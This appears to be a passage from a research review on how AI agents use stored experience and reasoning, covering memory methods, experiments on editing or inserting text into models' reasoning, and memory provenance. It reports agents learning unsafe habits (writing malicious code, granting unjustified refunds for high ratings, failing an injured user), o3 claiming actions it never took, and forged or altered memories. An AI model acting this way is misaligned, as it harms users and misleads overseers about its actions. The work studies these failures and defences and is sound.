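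Some evidence supports each half of the cycle separately. The evidence for the second half includes a faulty rule that GPT-5.4 wrote from failed attempts at the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The researchers tested whether a wrong rule changes what an agent does. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of reusable skills for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Each pair gave a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same situation. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40% of 30 tasks with the correct versions, 20% with the incorrect versions and 23% with no skills. The 20-point gap suggests that the agent followed the skills, whereas agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests relied only weakly on lessons. But the agent completed only about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 30.

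### Keeping trajectories and discarding advice

The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores every trajectory with its outcome but not the advice drawn from it. When a new task arrives, a model may write advice from similar trajectories, which the agent uses for that task only. The software then discards the advice, which prevents later agents from retrieving it and avoids the losses from repeated rewriting.

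The software first decides what kind of help to give. It can supply the old trajectories as they are, or have a model write action patterns from successes, a plan from successes, or warnings from failures. To choose, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each kind of help, or mode, a score:

$$U(\mu) = \hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the average reward when the software used mode $\mu$ on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with a small amount subtracted if a model had to write advice. The second term is a bonus for modes that the software has rarely tried. $N$ is the number of past tasks it looked up, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the mode, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

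In the paper's constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. With $N = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, a mode used twice gets a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{2.30/2} \approx 0.54$.

| Mode | What the agent reads | Times used | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The trajectories themselves | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | Action patterns from successes | 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
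| Strategic | A plan based on successes | 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | Warnings based on failures | 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The software chooses the corrective mode and retrieves three failures and a success. In the failures, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cabinets for the microwave. The model writes a warning against each mistake. The agent then picks up the egg, goes straight to the microwave, heats the egg and takes it to the table. The software saves this trajectory and deletes the warnings.

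In the real experiments, the software also explored by trying each mode in turn for the first three rounds and later choosing a mode at random a tenth of the time.

### How well Anti-Persistence works

The researchers tested three backbone models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows average success rates (%) over three runs after the last round. The agent has no memory in the first column and uses Reflexion's notes on failed attempts in the second.

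| Backbone and tasks | No memory | Reflexion | Stored trajectories | Stored lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
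| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, ALFWorld | 72.7 | **98.0** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, Reflexion did better on ALFWorld, and the store with both trajectories and lessons did better on ScienceWorld. Both gaps are small, about one task in each test set. Anti-Persistence's lead with Llama on WebShop is also small. ExpeL and AutoRefine, a system that prunes low-scoring lessons, did worse than Anti-Persistence in every row.

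The results are also evidence against storing lessons at all. In seven of the nine rows, agents with lessons, with or without trajectories, did worse than agents with only trajectories. With ExpeL's memory, Llama completed 7.2% of the ALFWorld chores, far fewer than with no memory.

The researchers compared Anti-Persistence with a version that saved the advice for later retrieval. Discarding the advice raised Llama's success by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop, and Qwen's by 3.3 and 6.7. The effects are large for Llama, but they don't show that errors were being reproduced, because saved advice could have lowered success just by appearing in prompts for tasks it didn't fit.

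The advantage also depends on the settings. On WebShop, Qwen scored 54.0% with the default settings. With eight other settings, which change how many records the software retrieves or how fast older results lose weight, it scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% it reached by rereading its trajectories. On ALFWorld, the same eight settings scored between 86.0% and 92.0%, above the 84.4% with trajectories alone. The researchers tested these settings on the same tasks as the main comparison, so the default may have scored best partly by luck. The claim that Anti-Persistence needs the fewest model calls also rests on a small difference, about 9.3 per task on average compared with 9.5 for stored trajectories.

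Another approach is to check lessons before storing them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson, Qwen's success on WebShop with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of reviewed lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. These results suggest that a lesson can seem sound to a strong reviewer and still not help with the next task, though the paper reports no uncertainty for the figures.

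Anti-Persistence doesn't fully prevent errors from returning. Temporary advice affects what the agent does, and the software keeps the resulting trajectory, from which a model may later write similar advice. The method also needs reliable outcomes, because it uses the benchmark's results to select successes and failures. An agent in ordinary use would have to rely on a fallible judge, as EHRAgent did.

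Discarding advice also makes an agent's actions harder to audit, because the stored trajectory shows what the agent did but not the advice it read beforehand. Someone investigating a bad purchase might never learn that a temporary rule had prompted it. Developers could avoid this by saving the advice in a separate log that agents can't read.

### Unsafe habits from successful experience

An accurate record of a real success can still teach an agent to behave badly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how agents that learn from experience can become less safe without anyone attacking them.

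In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B completed three rounds of ordinary software repairs and condensed them into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code. This fits a later finding by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues about experience from harmless tasks.

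It isn't clear why the strategies caused the change. They may have taught the agent to put finishing the job first, or any long block of coding advice might have made a malicious request look like routine work. A run with filler text in place of the strategies could help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

Shao and colleagues also studied agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each of their 40 cases gave the agent a history of past actions and feedback, then a new request for which repeating what had worked before would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models of the time acted against someone's interests in more than 60% of the cases. None of the models did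 so without the histories. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, and agents may follow histories written for them more closely than their own, as *Experience Rot* found.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own history, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had meanwhile granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It apparently learned from this that refunds earn high ratings, and it began to give them too freely. This suggests that a single episode can change an agent's behaviour, but one simulation with few test requests is too little evidence to estimate how often that happens.

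Everything in the refund record was true. The agent granted the refund, and the customer gave a high rating. A filter that keeps successful attempts would have kept this one, and a rule that deletes records based on later ratings would have tended to keep it too, because each further refund was likely to please another customer. To exclude the record, the filter would have had to check whether the refund was justified, which the rating didn't measure.

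Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and to decide independently. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate at which it produced working harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 cases, unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but in these tests the agents that received it were still considerably less safe than they had been with no memory.

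## Can an agent tell whether stored reasoning is its own and unaltered?

In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, the histories that misled agents came from the researchers, not the agents, and outsiders can also forge stored reasoning. A retrieved record reaches a model as text in its prompt, and the model usually has no other evidence of who wrote it. The wording around the record can also mislead. ReasoningBank introduces its lessons in the first person, and would do so even if a different model had written them or a developer had edited them.

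A person may remember writing an old note, but a model can't, because writing the note left its weights unchanged. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, therefore treats self-recognition as a judgement from statistical patterns in a text, made without any memory of producing it. A model would have to recognise its own style to identify a stored record as its own, and notice something that doesn't fit to detect an edit.

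### Edited reasoning

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Each model first solved problems from three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, a broad range of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and competition maths. The researchers then altered a random half of the reasoning traces and put all of them back into the model's own turn, as if it had just written them. Guessing whether a trace had been altered would be right 50% of the time.

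In early runs without a warning, the models did no better than chance. In the main tests, the researchers told the models that someone had access to their reasoning and might have changed it. In a separate test, they told the models how their reasoning had been changed and asked them to identify where. The last column gives that test's results on MMLU-Pro.

| Change to the reasoning | Could models tell that it had happened? | Could models find it? |
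|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | More often than with other changes | 42.5% to 89.5% |
| Delete one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Paraphrase one step | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Delete the second half | Mostly near chance, except in maths | Not tested |
| Paraphrase everything | Near chance, often below it | Not tested |
| Replace it with another model's reasoning | Mostly near chance | Not tested |

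Accuracy was higher on the maths problems, but there were only 30 of them, so each model's score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The models did about as well or worse when they had to spot a change while reasoning rather than afterwards.

The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate, which is easy to spot in the middle of a statistics problem. When Napa and colleagues instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell below chance. An edit to a stored lesson would probably be closer to the second kind, since it would concern the same subject as the lesson.

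Kimi located a deleted step because the reasoning went through the answer options in order but skipped from G to I. Qwen recognised some replaced traces because the reasoning had attached the wrong letters to the options. Any careful reader could have found these faults, so neither model needed to know its own style.

The researchers also repeated the detection test with traces from other models. On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at spotting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's. They conclude that the models detect oddities in any reasoning and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. This is plausible, but with 200 questions the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. The prompt also told the models when a trace came from another model, so the comparison tests only whether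 familiarity helps a model find edits. The replacement test in the last row of the table is better evidence on whether a model can recognise its own reasoning.

Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of this kind. In that informal work, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on maths problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions. An edit that reverses a lesson's advice may therefore be easier to detect than a paraphrase, at least if something in the prompt conflicts with the new advice.

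### Recognising finished answers

Models have sometimes done better at recognising their final answers. In a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 reliably distinguished its own text from text by people. Other studies found little or no such ability. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged 1,000 texts, 100 from each, and tended to attribute them to well-known model families regardless of the source.

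St. Amand and colleagues think these studies disagree because they asked the question differently. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They also did better when the texts appeared inside a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns.

Much of the apparent recognition was a judgement of quality. When models chose which of two answers was theirs and, separately, which was better, the two sets of results were closely related. Models were nearly always right when the other answer came from a model with a much lower Elo score (a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers). They did worse than chance when it came from a model with a higher score, because they claimed the better answer as their own. An agent might therefore be more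 likely to accept a lesson as its own after someone had improved it.

After controlling for answer quality, models could still recognise their own answers to some extent, but not in the format closest to a memory, where a single answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn. In that format, when the alternatives came from models with the same rating, every model's estimated accuracy was within 5 points of chance.

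Napa and colleagues suggest that the ability to recognise final answers may not extend to reasoning. But their tests used the same difficult format, with one trace at a time in the model's own turn, which may explain part of the difference. St. Amand and colleagues didn't test reasoning traces, so neither study compares final answers and reasoning under the same conditions.

### Confusion within one conversation

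A model can lose track of what it wrote even during a single conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a memory test from psychology for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and copied the second. In the other half, it received one word and made up a partner. The model had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

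When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. When asked only after a series of 10 or 20 pairs, with no feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most of the models could barely distinguish the two and tended to answer "supplied", but Llama 3.3 70B did much better than chance.

This may partly reflect the software settings. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at its default, so if a conversation outgrew it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt. The models are also fairly small and old by current standards. Still, they more often denied writing their own words than claimed someone else's, which is unexpected for anyone who worries that models claim too much.

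### Text inserted into a model's turn

Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed frontier models, because providers don't let outsiders insert text into the models' hidden reasoning, but they suspect that such models would do best. Researchers have inserted visible text into some closed models' replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from outside.

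Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompt, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning. A model's failure to report an insertion under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect the insertion. For closed models, this "reasoning" was visible text marked as thinking, so the result doesn't fill the gap in Napa and colleagues' study.

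Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also gave models records of coding agents at work, which resemble the raw records in a memory store. Opus 4.5 was the best at distinguishing its own records from those of other models, but it was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the cues had little to do with authorship:

- GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a record if the agent had succeeded at the task.
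- Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Removing the tags substantially changed its verdicts.
- Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

Many agent memory systems store only successes, so an agent with a preference for successful records would tend to accept whatever is in such a store as its own.

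In a further test with 14 models, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations. When asked, several models could pick out the replaced turns. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80, where chance is 0.50. But when the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. An agent at work is in the same position, because nobody asks it to check who wrote its memories before it uses them.

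### Checking against an earlier intention

A model that disowns inserted text might be judging only whether the words look likely, or it might be comparing them with what it had been about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

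Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern of activations that represents "bread" while the model processed the text before the reply. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the same pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model therefore judged whether it had intended the word at least partly from activations that preceded it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and weaker or absent in others.

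Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In another experiment, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated that experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong but often couldn't identify it, and tended to name common, concrete things instead.

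*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports another internal sign that models recognize their own text. Models trained as assistants predict the next word with markedly more certainty when they continue text they wrote. But when such a model explicitly reports an insertion, it uses a separate mechanism that becomes active only just before it gives its verdict. This could help explain why models can sometimes identify inserted text when asked but seldom mention it otherwise.

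The check that Lindsey found probably can't help with most stored records, because it depends on activations from just before the text appeared, and a memory store doesn't keep those. The same model would recompute them if the software replayed the entire old conversation word for word. But when the software pastes a lesson into a new prompt, the text before it is different, so the activations before it don't represent an intention to write that lesson. The model can only judge whether the lesson reads like something it might have written.

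### Retrieved records are a different case

In all these experiments, the text was in the model's current reasoning, its current conversation or a sample it had to judge. None tested entries retrieved from a memory store, and models could be better or worse at telling whether those are their own and unaltered.

A short lesson gives an agent very little evidence of who wrote it or whether it has been altered. "Compare prices first" has no distinctive style, so almost any model could have written it. If someone changed it to "Compare ratings first", the new version would look just as natural, and the shopping agent would have no original to compare it with. A raw trajectory contains more evidence, such as the format of the tool calls and the agreement between its thoughts and actions. An agent that could open the trajectory might notice that an edited lesson didn't match it, unless someone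 had edited the trajectory too.

An agent that doesn't recognise a record may still trust it. In the lock task, agents acted on reasoning written for a different history, even when the prompt contained the correct facts. An agent might do the same with a memory, whether or not it could tell who wrote it.

### What a record of origin can establish

Software can settle some of these questions without relying on the model's judgement, by storing where each memory came from. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a format in which each entry records its writer (a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source), the time of writing, a level of trust and the identifiers of any earlier entries it was derived from.

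The entry also includes hashes of the original data and of the prompt at the time of writing. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The software then signs the whole entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since it was signed, but can't use that key to sign a new one.

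*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a similar design, in which each memory links back to the user's request and the tool call that produced its content. Memories also expire, so old ones don't pile up.

Suppose the shopping agent's lesson had such a record.

| Information | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Which agent or person the software named as the author | Whether the software named the right one |
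| Time | When the software says it saved the lesson | Whether the lesson still applies |
| Source trajectory | Which purchase to compare the lesson with | Whether the lesson follows from that purchase |
| Signature | That nobody without the key has changed the entry since signing | Whether the text was true when the software signed it |

If the software had also signed the cable trajectory, the signature would protect the sentence "I compared all five prices" from later edits, even though the agent had taken the top result without comparing them. A record of origin helps with record accuracy because a reader can use it to find the right original, but it can't improve trace faithfulness.

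Links between entries are limited too, because they can list what the model had in front of it when it wrote a lesson but not which parts it used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates influence from support for a similar reason, noting that a false memory can cause an action without giving any evidence for it. The links are still useful for repairs, because a developer who finds a faulty rule could follow them to every later lesson derived from it. That information was missing in the example of the deleted shopping rule that came back.

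The software has to check each entry before retrieval and leave out any that fail. A language model can't reliably verify a signature by reading it, and a note in the prompt that a memory is "verified" could itself be forged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of traces protected against tampering in the work they reviewed, so an existing memory system may not have this protection.

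## Does stored reasoning make an agent more consistent and more accurate about itself?

Stored reasoning could help an agent repeat an earlier choice, give the same reasons for it, or describe its own tendencies correctly. A false record can make the agent's choices and reasons more consistent while making its self-description less accurate.

Suppose the shopping agent's user wants a second HDMI cable. The agent's notes record which cable it bought and that it compared all five prices, although it really took the top result. The shop now lists its cables in a different order.

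| What a researcher could check | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent buy the same cable? | No, it takes the new top result | Yes, it looks for the cable in its notes |
| Does it give the same reason? | No, this time it mentions good reviews | Yes, it cites the price comparison |
| Does it admit that it may favour top results? | Yes, when someone asks | No, it points to the price comparison |

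When the user then asks for a phone case, the agent takes the top result with or without the notes, so its denial is wrong.

A false note can also become accurate if the agent acts on it. For example, if the agent reads that it compares prices and then starts doing so, the note is wrong about the first purchase but right about later ones. A test of self-description therefore has to specify which behaviour the description should match.

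### Sticking with a visible answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change their first answer when they can see it. Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, a second prompt either showed its answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also contained invented advice, attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

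The table shows how often the model's final answer differed from its first one.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Visible answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

With blank advice, the model never changed a visible answer. It usually rejected a visible answer that was plainly wrong, so it wasn't just copying. When the researchers replaced its correct answers with wrong ones in an easy task about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with only 8.8% of its own.

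The last row of the table matters most for agent memory. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it no longer made the tested model less likely to change its answer. An agent might therefore hold more firmly to a lesson that the prompt presents as the agent's own, as ReasoningBank's prompt does. But this test used single-letter answers in a short conversation, and no published experiment seems to have repeated it with lessons from a memory store.

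Greater consistency didn't always mean worse judgement. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner. If the reasoner gives its first answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other option, the new probability should be

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$, confidence in the first answer should fall to about 0.63, so the reasoner should keep that answer. When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers.

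Seeing the first answer offset much of this overreaction. With opposing advice, the model was underconfident by 0.30 on average when the answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.09 when it was visible. With blank advice, its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible. A stored answer may help a model that gives in too easily to criticism, but it can also make the model more confident without new evidence.

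Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it, though newer models may behave differently. Chua and Evans's hint tests suggest that an agent with this tendency might not report it.

### Keeping to a plan

On longer tasks, an agent may store a plan or strategy to follow. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) inserted a passage into an agent's prompt that committed it to a strategy, and compared this with filler text of the same length. The agent's behaviour varied less with the commitment than with the filler, but its accuracy did not differ significantly. The agent consistently answered 89 questions correctly without any inserted text, and still did so for 88 of them with the commitment.

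When the commitment was compared with no inserted text, its effect on variability did not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the difference between the commitment and the filler may therefore be because the filler made the agent more erratic.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports a much larger effect from removing an agent's store of commitments while it played ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but departed from it at essentially every opportunity without it (a score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1). Only two of the three runs without the store produced a score, and all three used the same game.

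The measure itself may produce part of the effect. The software worked out in the background what the plan would have been and checked whether the agent followed it. An agent that can't see a plan will probably depart from it even when it plays sensibly, so the score doesn't show whether it played worse.

### Reading a reason or reconstructing one

When someone asks an agent why it made an earlier choice, the agent can read its stored reason or work one out from what remains in the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two, using a guessing game to test Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

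The model was given ten options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, the text was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When later asked for its choice, the model gave answers spread across the ten options. A reader who saw only one conversation might have thought the model was recalling an earlier choice, but it was making the choice when asked.

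In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the model gave that option about 99.9% of its probability. When the model had named an option itself and Shkolnikov left that answer in the conversation, the model favoured the same option in about 99% of continuations.

The explanations followed the same pattern. Without a stored reason, the model justified whichever option it had named. When the prompt contained both a choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason. But the researcher had supplied both, so the test couldn't show whether a stored reason is a true account of a model's own decision. A model would presumably repeat a false reason just as readily.

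*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether written reasons help a model resist a false claim about its own choice. Fifteen models each chose the better response in 200 pairs of AI responses and explained each choice. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response better.

Nine of the models accepted at most 1.5% of the false claims, while the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had explained that it chose response B because B tried to offer practical steps. After the false claim, it praised response A as focused and clear, even though its original explanation was still in the conversation.

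In a further test, the models gave only the letter of the option they chose, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, although the letter it had chosen was still in the prompt. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the claims, although Wu's abstract presents the surge as general. One became less likely to accept them, and six rejected nearly all of them in both versions. Written reasons therefore helped some models keep track of what they had chosen, but others could do so without them.

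Having their explanations still in the conversation did little to help models resist pressure to change their choice. When the user correctly named a model's choice but argued for the other response, models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

Wu also cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. The shopping agent's explanation similarly leaves out something that influenced its choice.

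Even a complete reasoning trace includes text written after the agent's choice has settled. Okcu and colleagues checked which action agents favoured at different points in their reasoning. The preference switched six times on average and typically settled around the middle of the trace. Before it settled, 68% of the sentences described the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. The later text can still be true, but a summary based mainly on the end of a trace could miss much of what led to the choice.

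An agent might also store a reason why its action worked, which is a separate claim from why it chose the action. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared how often models' actions succeeded with how often their explanations were right. It tested them on compiler optimisation (adjusting how software turns code into a program) and on tuning the settings used to train a model. In one domain, the models could observe little of what determined the result, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other, they could observe more, and their explanations were right more often, by 30 points.

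The combined difference is 61 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91, and two domains are too few to show that visibility caused it. Still, an agent that stores its successes could easily save a good action with a wrong explanation of why it worked. Repeating the action would bring more successes, which might make the explanation look better supported than it is.

### Claims about actions that never happened

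In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Transluce suggested that missing reasoning from earlier turns might be one cause. OpenAI's software discarded that reasoning after each turn, so a model asked how it had reached a result had to reconstruct the work or answer that it couldn't tell.

Losing its earlier reasoning could explain why a model invents details to defend a false claim about what it did. It explains the original claim less well, because the model still had its current reasoning when it made that claim. Keeping the reasoning might therefore have helped with follow-up questions without preventing the original claim.

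To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to ask the same model about the same actions with and without access to its earlier reasoning. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist for o3 or its successors. OpenAI now lets GPT-5.6 draw on reasoning from all turns by default, but this is not evidence that false claims about past actions have become rarer.

Later work by OpenAI tried to train models to admit their faults. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it broke rules, the model gave these results across five tests for hallucination:

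| What the model did | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, so some cases are missing from this breakdown. In the cases it covers, the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations but also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated, so a confession was good evidence of a hallucination but not proof. These results don't compare models with and without their earlier reasoning, so they don't test Transluce's hypothesis.

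According to the same article, models won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. A stored account of comparing prices could make this worse for the shopping agent, because its memory would contain no sign that it had anything to confess.

### Self-descriptions as instructions

Some agents store an explicit description of themselves, which in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) consists of numerical trait scores. An agent with scores of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.18, and pessimism recorded as its dominant disposition, called itself deeply pessimistic. A control agent with scores of 0.43, 0.49 and 0.49, and no dominant disposition, called itself balanced.

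Both descriptions matched the stored scores, but that shows only that the agents could put their records into words. The pessimistic agent also reported that its disposition had last changed at step 12, and added, "Whatever happened then only reinforced my pessimism." It apparently knew when the change happened but not what caused it, and interpreted it anyway.

A stored description can also act as an instruction. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a description that emphasised careful reasoning and attention to uncertainty, then replaced it with one that emphasised quick, decisive answers. In some runs, the agent built up memories under the new description. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's responses to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

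| Description and memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Changing the description alone raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original, about two-thirds of the shift remained:

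$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The agent's description was careful again, but its behaviour no longer matched it. The memories recorded users who preferred speed and confidence, which could make any agent more decisive, so the mismatch doesn't show that the edited description had survived in memory. Tallam didn't give the same memories to an agent that had kept the careful description throughout, so the experiment can't separate the users' influence from that of the edited description. Five tasks are also too few for a reliable estimate.

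*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) separated an agent's memory from its assigned persona more directly, by giving the accumulated memory of an agent with an authoritarian persona to an agent with a different one. The researchers conclude that experience alone can shift an agent's measured behaviour. But an agent's persona influences what it writes in its memory, so the transferred memory still carried some of the old persona. The experiment also transferred the whole memory, so it didn't isolate the effect of stored reasoning.

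None of these experiments tests whether stored reasoning makes an agent's self-description more accurate. A test would require changing the stored reasoning, asking the agent to describe its tendencies, and comparing its answers with its behaviour in new situations. No published experiment seems to have done all three.

### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied 25 agents that could revise their self-descriptions after reflecting on their memories. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each had a fixed original profile and an editable copy that listed its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries. The agent rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. When the ratings' total reached a set threshold, the model received both profiles and some important memories, and decided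 whether to revise the copy.

Across nine runs of up to 300 steps, agents added 111 new moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent added, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its profile five times without completing a single trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

The set-up may have encouraged these insightful-sounding statements. The prompt asked each agent to compare its original and current profiles and decide whether it had changed, which could imply that change was expected. The model's training may also favour this kind of language. To distinguish these explanations, Ng and colleagues need to run a version without assigned personas, which they had not yet done.

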